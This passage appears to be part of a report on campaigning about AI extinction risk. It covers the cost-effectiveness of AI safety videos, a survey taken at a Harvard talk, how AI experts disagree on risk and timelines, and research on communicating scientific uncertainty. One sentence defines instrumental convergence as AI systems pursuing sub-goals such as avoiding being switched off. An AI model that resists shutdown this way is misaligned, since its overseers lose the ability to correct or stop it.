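The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Where creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The other three terms are judgements. The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for influential viewers. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles. Alignment, scored from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear.

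The weights can matter more than the viewing figures. Suppose a 12-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and viewers watch 33% of it on average. That is 396,000 minutes, or about 40 minutes per dollar. If the scorer gives the audience a weight of 5 and leaves the other weights at 1, the result rises to nearly 200, within the range of 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen reported for good channels.

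They compared this range with the cost of buying attention directly. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or $30 per thousand views, which is close to the price assumed in the advertising example above. At that price, a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advert also buys about 8 minutes, or 24 if its mostly American audience gets a weight of 3. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. These comparisons favour the videos, which received all three quality weights, while the adverts received one at most. The advert figures exclude production costs.

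The audience weights suit recruiting researchers better than winning public support. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and that of Rational Animations, an animation channel, a weight of 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. That is a good reason to value his audience for recruitment, but a campaign that wants votes for a treaty should give a future researcher about the same weight as any other voter.

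Some of the data were also wrong or in dispute. One creator complained that the estimate of viewing time for his short videos was ten times too low and that Abramovitch had overstated his costs threefold. His own figures raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended his cost figure, which included weeks of unpaid work. With Abramovitch's costs and the creator's viewing time, the score would be about 120, still nearly seven times the published one. The same creator said that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, so the assumption of 33% may be far too high for long recordings.

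Both men also had an interest in the result. In the introduction to *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, another version of the estimate, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects at Manifund, the funding platform he works on, and that Manifund might support more of them. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* then gave a similar estimate, about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, in its pitch for a programme to train 20 more creators. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, and Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet so that others could change the weights. But funders should check the inputs before using the estimate to choose between channels.

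More fundamentally, minutes watched measure attention, which is usually not a campaign's goal. In May 2025 a fairly obscure YouTube channel, Siliconversations, published a video showing how quickly viewers could email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or roughly one for every 40 views. A video with ten times the watching time but only a link in the description could easily produce fewer. For mobilisation, the useful measure is the cost per email or call, which a campaign can track directly.

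### Books and live events

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A book gives its authors several hours to answer objections they couldn't even mention in an advert. Few people will buy a book with that title unless they are already interested in the subject. But newspapers can review it and bookshops can invite the authors to speak, which lets them reach people who never read it.

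One such event took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and counterarguments for 35 with Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, and took audience questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported how these estimates changed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

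| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.)

The talk seems to have influenced newcomers most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates, but with a group that small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The fall among self-described experts came from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

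The pattern across the groups could also be partly due to the survey's timing. People reported how much they had heard before the event only after it ended. Those who had just changed their minds might have underestimated what they knew that morning, which would put the people who moved most into the "a little" group. Organisers can avoid this by asking the question as people arrive.

The whole group's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how much people's views changed. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so a few people moving up a range were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

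The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Half of the attendees did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have given the answers Soares hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write up the results, so a repeat by an independent team would be more informative than another event with the same team.

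Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject beforehand. To reach more newcomers, an organiser could give the same talk to a group that meets for another reason, such as a union branch or a church group, and survey everyone in the room before announcing the topic.

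## What AI experts disagree about and how the public sees it

Any campaign that cites expert warnings about AI will eventually face an expert who disagrees. Experts disagree about four separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon powerful systems will arrive, which harms deserve priority, and what governments and companies should do. News reports tend to treat these as one dispute about AI risk, but an answer to one doesn't settle the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, has long doubted that large language models will lead to human-level AI, yet he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

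### How likely a catastrophe is

Individual experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates in between. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

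Even identical figures can refer to different events. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that a panel of more than 270 experts also gave a figure of 10%, but for the chance of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A single bad hurricane can cause losses above that threshold, so the panel's figure covers disasters far smaller than extinction.

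Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find where the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast diverge. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems countering bad ones, so people can fix failures as they arise. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a bug, and humanity might not survive the first failure. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Across all the podcast's arguments about existential risk, roughly two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11% were over values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers, but a campaign that accuses sceptics of not caring about humanity would probably be wrong about most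 of them.

Surveys give a better idea of how common each view is. The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Their median answer was 5%.

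AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. The doubling may exaggerate the change, because people favour round numbers and a modest shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

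A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, so LeCun and Yampolskiy are both outside the middle half. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concluded from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything". A reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Similarly, a passenger would refuse to board a plane with either chance of crashing. But engineers can estimate crash risk from millions of past flights, while AI researchers have no such record for superintelligence.

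### How soon powerful systems will arrive

AI Impacts also asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. But the answer to a similar-sounding question, about when every occupation could be automated, was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

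Many experts doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of an association of AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed and 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

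Views on timing affect views on policy, even among people who fear the same outcome. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 may consider it deadly and still think a ban can wait. Action is more urgent for Yoshua Bengio, who has said that human-level AI might be only a few years away.

### Which harms deserve priority

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. They analysed 4,260 responses, which included 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team counted worries about controlling AI (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, but the three categories together come to at most 8.4%.

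These results seem to contradict AI Impacts' median of 10%, but the researchers were answering different questions.

| What researchers had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (AI Impacts) | 51% said 10% or more |
| Rate their concern about powerful AI with badly set goals (AI Impacts) | 46% were substantially or extremely concerned |
| Name the one thing that worries them most (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% named existential risk |

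A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still write "misinformation", which is already happening, when a survey asks for only one concern. The surveys also agree on the order of concerns. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, far more than the 46% in the table.

Both teams have a point of view. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a "corrective" to the emphasis on long-term risks, and object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and asks researchers to predict things they can't know. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is. Only a small share of the researchers invited to either survey answered (7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues), and those who didn't may think differently.

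In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people receive. Someone who hears only that he dismisses an AI takeover could wrongly conclude that he thinks AI is harmless.

### What should be done

People who agree that AI could kill everyone want different policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of superintelligence and argued in 2023 that countries should enforce limits on computing power with air strikes on data centres if necessary. Bengio and Hinton signed the 2025 call for a conditional prohibition, while Dario Amodei wants companies to keep building more powerful models at a slower pace.

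The wider field is just as divided. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% between the last two surveys. Researchers answered before the AI security incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the most advanced AI, but only 103 people responded, so the margin of error is about 9 points.

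### Who counts as an expert

Part of the disagreement depends on whom researchers ask. AI Impacts invites authors from six leading conferences and journals, which probably leaves out many employees of the most advanced AI companies because those companies now publish less. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included 272 people with at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications, but only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

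Some AI experts, such as those who build image-recognition software, may never have studied how an AI system could escape human control. Those who have studied it for years probably chose the subject because they already thought it was serious. A campaign that quotes "AI experts" should therefore say which kind it means.

Field tested whether people who know more about AI safety research are more concerned about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111, mostly academics. One question covered instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only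 about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some sceptics may doubt the risk because they don't know the research. The reverse is also possible, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who are likely to be both worried and familiar with the terms, and they alone could produce some of the correlation. Field also gave participants a text chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story, but none of the texts had a clear effect on their views. That counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, although the texts were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

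In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. They may think that the danger is real and deserves research, but that newspapers exaggerate it.

### Experts are more optimistic than the public

A Pew Research Center report published in 2025 compared the views of American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. It found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. It also found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed a similar gap over job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of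 experts.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

Asking people to listen to experts could backfire for a campaign on AI risk, because many Americans would become more favourable to AI in general if they adopted the average expert's view of it. But experts who are optimistic about AI can also be worried about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public who did. Pew also found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

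The public may now be keener than researchers to slow AI development. In an October 2026 poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The comparison with the even split AI Impacts found among researchers is rough, because the questions differed and were asked nearly two years apart. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

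### How the press presents the disputes

Brauner and colleagues summarise several studies of news coverage. Fast and Horvitz studied three decades of the New York Times and found more positive than negative coverage of AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's release and found that coverage had increased and become more negative. Such studies measure tone, and a negative article can still describe the experts' disagreements accurately.

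People often misreport surveys of AI researchers by shortening the question. In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out that 5% was the median of widely scattered answers and that the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Campaigners make the same mistake. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view among researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

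Headlines can also merge different warnings. Under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control might lead to extinction, but Christiano doesn't say in the quoted passage that it would.

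Even accurate headlines can leave different impressions. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of researchers wanted to slow advanced AI. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those surveyed wanted to slow or stop it. Both were probably describing the Cybernews survey, with Sandle combining the researchers who wanted to slow advanced AI with those who wanted to stop it.

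Other stories treat the dispute as a contest. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, described "doomers" as losing the argument for two years and then returning to prominence in September 2026. Experts who refuse to pick a side don't fit easily into such a story. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

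### What a campaign can truthfully say

The statement "Experts warn that AI could cause human extinction" is true, because Hinton, Bengio and many others have said so. But it misleads people if they take it to mean that experts as a group expect extinction or support the campaign's policy.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Half of the AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Yes, in AI Impacts' latest survey |
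| AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone | No, because 10% is a median and the question included disempowerment |
| Most AI researchers surveyed want more research on AI safety | Yes, 72% in the same survey |
| Most AI researchers want to slow AI down | No, about a third did in December 2024 |
| Extinction is AI researchers' biggest worry | No, few name it first |

The first claim is too long for a placard, but it would fit in a leaflet or an interview. A campaign should put the survey's date and response rate on its website, where journalists can check them. It should also state the danger and the remedy in separate sentences. Hinton's estimate is evidence that a leading scientist thinks AI could kill everyone, and his signature on the 2025 statement is evidence that he supports a conditional prohibition. A researcher who only ticked "10%" in a survey has not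 endorsed a ban or a slowdown.

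## What visible disagreement does to public trust, and how campaigns can handle it

Suppose a viewer hears Geoffrey Hinton warn on television that AI could kill everyone, and then hears Yann LeCun dismiss the idea. She may decide that Hinton doesn't know what he is talking about. She may still trust him but think he is probably wrong. Or she may have no idea who is right and support a treaty anyway, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Her trust in the speaker, her belief in the claim and her support for action can each change without the others, so a campaign that measures only one of them could misjudge the programme's effect.

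*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) notes that many scientists and policymakers assume admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent and helps their critics. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness may instead build trust. Researchers have tested both ideas on subjects such as vaccines, climate change, food and medicine. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test in which members of the public saw AI experts disagree, so AI campaigns have to rely on evidence from those other subjects.

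### Belief suffers more than trust

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared people who read a message about science that included uncertainty with people who read a version without it. Gustafson and Rice separated disagreement among experts or studies, which they call consensus uncertainty, from error ranges, admitted gaps in knowledge and the general caveat that later research could overturn any finding. Most of the harmful effects came from disagreement. In one experiment in their table, on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge, so their conclusion that it never had a positive effect is slightly too strong.

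They list 17 publications in which disagreement did harm. In ten, participants thought scientists were less certain, which is hardly surprising after reading that scientists disagree. In seven, participants became less favourable to the claim or the advice. Only four found that the source lost credibility. (Some publications found more than one kind of harm.)

In an earlier experiment, Gustafson and Rice measured belief, credibility and intentions separately (*The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, 2019). They gave 2,247 Americans a mock news article about climate change, labels on genetically modified food or the dangers of vibrating farm machinery. Only the articles that mentioned disagreement had a pattern of harmful effects, and these were small and limited to climate change.

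Counting results this way doesn't show how large the effects are. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged effect sizes across 43 articles. Disagreement had a small negative effect on attitudes (d = −0.12) and no effect on credibility.

To turn d into numbers of people, imagine that opinions form a bell curve and that half the audience starts out believing the claim. Afterwards,

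share who believe = Φ(d)

where Φ(d) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d. For d = −0.12 this gives about 45%, so five people in every hundred would stop believing the claim.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked only at trust. Across 28 studies, telling people about uncertainty had no overall effect on how much they trusted the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws. But the paper pooled different kinds of uncertainty, so disagreement could still lower trust a little without affecting the average.

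Together, these syntheses suggest that disagreement makes people slightly less likely to accept a claim but has little effect, on average, on their trust in the person making it. The syntheses conflict only if "trust" is used to mean both outcomes. This is fairly good news for campaigns, since a speaker who keeps the audience's trust can return to the argument later.

Guo and colleagues found that error ranges also made attitudes slightly less favorable (d = −0.15), whereas Gustafson and Rice found no harm from them. Part of this conflict probably comes from method, because reviewers who count significant results can miss an effect that is too small for single studies to detect. For example, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combined four studies and found that giving a numerical range lowered trust in the numbers by d = −0.15, although some of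 the studies showed no significant drop on their own. Gustafson and Rice had recorded that research as showing no harm from ranges.

This evidence comes from artificial conditions. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 27 of the 28 experiments on trust used fictitious texts, and nearly all measured trust immediately after people read them. Gustafson and Rice also excluded experiments that spread the uncertainty over several messages, but many people hear about AI that way. They might hear Hinton on the radio in March and LeCun on a podcast in June.

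### How people make sense of a dispute

When experts disagree, some people conclude that nobody knows the answer. People often judge a claim by something like the average of the expert opinions they have heard, so each dissenter lowers that average. Gustafson and Rice point out that disagreement, unlike an error range, also gives people direct evidence against the claim. So a viewer who becomes less sure about extinction after hearing LeCun is not making a mistake. A campaign can fairly complain only if the account she heard distorts what experts think.

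When experts disagree, some people suspect them of being incompetent or biased. In research that van der Bles and colleagues review, experts who were evenly split over whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease tended to seem less credible than experts who all agreed that the question was uncertain. But in another study in the same review, readers expressed more trust when outside researchers raised doubts about the research than when the scientists who had done it did.

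Average trust can also stay the same while different parts of it change. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* separates a source's ability from its integrity and benevolence, and cites a study by Johnson and Slovic in which admitting uncertainty made a source seem more honest but less competent. Americans rate AI scientists' competence well above their trustworthiness, so these scientists might gain more than they lose by admitting uncertainty.

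A third reaction is to side with the expert who supports one's existing opinion. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily in which people read that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety. Supporters of vaccines became more supportive, and opponents became more opposed.

Existing opinions also affect how people respond when a communicator admits uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, gave about 1,600 people evidence on COVID-19 vaccines or extreme weather, with or without an admission that it was uncertain. The admission lowered trust among people whose beliefs fitted the evidence and raised it among those whose beliefs did not. A campaigner who admits doubt may therefore gain trust from sceptics and lose some from supporters, and the two effects could cancel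 out in an average.

The critic's expertise also affects how much audiences trust a scientist. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three small experiments in which a total of 320 people read a scientist's claim followed by an objection. Participants trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the objector had no relevant expertise. A campaign can use this finding when its critic is an investor or a newspaper columnist, but not when the critic is LeCun, whose credentials match Hinton's.

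### When balance misleads

False balance is coverage that gives a minority expert view the same weight as the majority view. The best-known experiments concern vaccines. Gustafson and Rice report that in an experiment by Dixon and Clarke, a message portraying vaccine safety as uncertain made people doubt vaccines more and think scientists were more divided. Koehler found that disagreement had similar effects on beliefs about economic questions, so the problem extends beyond medicine. Journalists may be able to avoid the harm by explaining where most of the evidence points. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a message that included a caveat and the weight of the evidence strengthened people's belief that scientists were certain about vaccines and autism.

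Whether a debate about AI is falsely balanced depends on the question. AI Impacts found researchers evenly divided between wanting faster and slower development, so a programme with one guest on each side would represent them fairly, though it would leave out those who liked the current pace. But most researchers wanted more research on AI safety, so a programme with one guest for and one against it would mislead viewers.

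Debates about the chance of extinction can also mislead by leaving out the middle of the range. If a producer invites LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, viewers will hear from both extremes but not from the half of researchers whose estimates lie between 1% and 25%. Adding a third guest who thinks the chance is 5% or 10% would make the programme more accurate, though probably less entertaining.

A campaign that asks broadcasters to report how many experts hold each view should accept the same reporting when its own view is in the minority.

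### What consensus messages achieve

If disagreement weakens belief, telling people that experts agree should strengthen it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on such messages, covering climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by g = 0.55, but their own belief in the facts by only g = 0.12 (g here means the same as d). In an audience that was split evenly beforehand, about 71% would end up on the higher side for perceived agreement, and 55% for belief.

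Researchers who promote these messages often rely on the gateway belief model. It holds that people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept the facts and worry about them, which makes them more supportive of action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured these outcomes. The researchers told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and compared them with people who read an unrelated message.

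| Outcome | Effect (d) | Share of an evenly split audience on the higher side afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The estimated effects on worry and support are small enough that the true effects could be zero. The study doesn't refute the gateway model, because it measured direct effects and couldn't trace whether a change in one belief led to a change in the next. Some other studies, mostly American, have found that consensus messages raise support for action. But a campaign shouldn't expect one message about experts to win the votes it needs for a policy.

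Another group in the same study also learned that 88% of surveyed UN climate panel authors consider climate change a crisis. This extra figure did not further increase belief, worry or support. Participants may have already guessed it fairly accurately, or 88% may be too low to persuade people because it reminds them that some experts dissent. If it is too low, campaigns on AI have a problem, since no claim about extinction has nearly that much support among researchers.

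Opponents of consensus messages worry about reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no overall evidence that the messages backfire. But in an experiment described by Gustafson and Rice, Aklin and Urpelainen varied the share of experts said to agree on an environmental policy from 60% to 98%. More agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who didn't, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion.

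According to a summary on Cultural Cognition, the law professor Dan Kahan questions more generally whether laboratory effects last in ordinary life, where people hear rival messages and use their opinions to show which group they belong to.

### Why AI may be different

Consensus messages on climate change work mainly by correcting people's underestimate of how many scientists agree. Before reading anything, participants in the 27 countries guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed. AI campaigns have no similar underestimate of the danger to correct, because the public tends to think AI is more dangerous than experts do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts on 18 possible risks and found that voters thought the risks were more likely.

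People who hear that most AI experts expect great benefits might assume that those experts see little danger, even though many of them see both. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), but the link was much weaker among experts (−0.30).

Doubt also favours different choices in different fields. It works against scientists' advice on vaccines and climate change, because an unsure parent can leave a child unvaccinated and an unsure government can carry on burning coal. But someone who hears that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is safe might decide that there is nothing to worry about, or that nobody should build it until the experts agree. The experiments on vaccines and climate can't show which reaction is more common.

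Finally, climate scientists agree about a change that is already under way, while AI experts are forecasting something that has never happened. The dispute among AI experts is also real, whereas most of the experiments used invented disputes, often between unknown scientists. People who already admire Hinton or LeCun may not react as they would to two strangers.

### Four ways to present the disagreement

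A campaign can handle the disagreement in at least four ways, each of which leads to a different message.

| Approach | What a campaign might say |
|---|---|
| State only what most experts agree on | Most AI researchers surveyed want more research on safety. |
| Give a range and reasons | Half of researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment between 1% and 25%. They disagree about whether people could fix failures in time. |
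| Argue for precaution | Experts can't agree that superintelligence would be safe, so nobody should build it yet. |
| Debate openly | Come and hear a scientist who thinks we are wrong. |

Campaigns that state only what experts agree on make the best use of the evidence on consensus messages and give critics little to attack. But widely shared views about AI tend to be mild. Agreement that more safety research is needed supports funding it, but not a ban. The aluminium research suggests a bolder version, in which scientists who disagree about the probability of extinction jointly declare that nobody knows how to rule it out. A sceptic who put the chance at 2% could sign that statement, though one who put it at zero could not.

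Evidence from the pandemic suggests that campaigns could lose public trust if they overstate agreement by saying that "experts agree" AI could wipe out humanity. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think scientists and officials overstated their confidence about COVID-19 and lost public trust when the evidence changed. Experiments support that account. In a study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard at the start that the figure was uncertain. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, likewise found that admitting uncertainty protected a fictitious health authority from losing trust when its findings changed.

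Governments have made the same mistake with higher stakes. Before the invasion of Iraq, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that omitted or played down doubts in the original intelligence. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that inspectors later found no active weapons of mass destruction, and an official review criticised the missing caveats but found no deliberate distortion.

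Even setting honesty aside, an AI campaign would risk too much for too little by falsely claiming an expert consensus. A true consensus message changes the beliefs of about five people in a hundred and may change no one's views on policy. A false one can gain little more than that, and journalists can easily disprove it by calling a dissenter such as LeCun. The campaign would then have damaged public trust, which ordinary disagreement among experts mostly leaves intact.

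Some evidence supports giving a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. Dries and colleagues cite research in which Republicans in particular viewed climate scientists more favourably when a forecast came with a range. Explaining the limits of an estimate also seems to help. In an earthquake experiment that Gustafson and Rice include, people trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with such an explanation.

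These results may be too encouraging for AI. The range around a COVID-19 statistic reflects imprecise measurement, and the experts may all accept it, but the range from 1% to 25% exists because researchers disagree, so the audience may react to it as a dispute. The AI range is also very wide, and in a small study of medical side effects in the same review, only the widest ranges affected people's responses. A campaign that gives such a range should therefore explain why the experts' estimates differ.

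The argument for precaution is that expert disagreement is a reason to wait. A regulator wouldn't approve a medicine if only half of its advisers thought it was safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, which it would keep prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Under that rule, a public argument between Hinton and LeCun helps the campaign because it shows that no consensus exists.

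Opponents can turn the same argument around by pointing out that experts also disagree about whether a ban would be safe, since it might delay medical treatments or give China the lead. They can add that requiring consensus lets a determined minority block the technology forever. The argument can also fail because people sometimes treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on as before.

The experiment closest to the precaution argument is Markon and Lemyre's study of contaminated tap water, which had 434 participants. Gustafson and Rice report that admitting gaps in knowledge made people in the study more willing to follow the advice, while disagreement made them trust the source less. If that holds for AI, a campaign should base its case on what nobody knows, such as how to keep control of a superintelligent system, and spend less time describing disagreement among experts.

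Open debate is the most transparent approach, and it lets the audience hear objections that it will probably meet anyway, but it also draws the most attention to the disagreement. The nearest evidence on AI comes from Nate Soares's event at Harvard, where he faced counterarguments after his talk. Kestin and Soares found that the share of attendees who called the risk a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. They also found that attendees on the whole became more confident in their estimates of the risk, so hearing the counterarguments evidently didn't persuade them that nobody knows how large it is.

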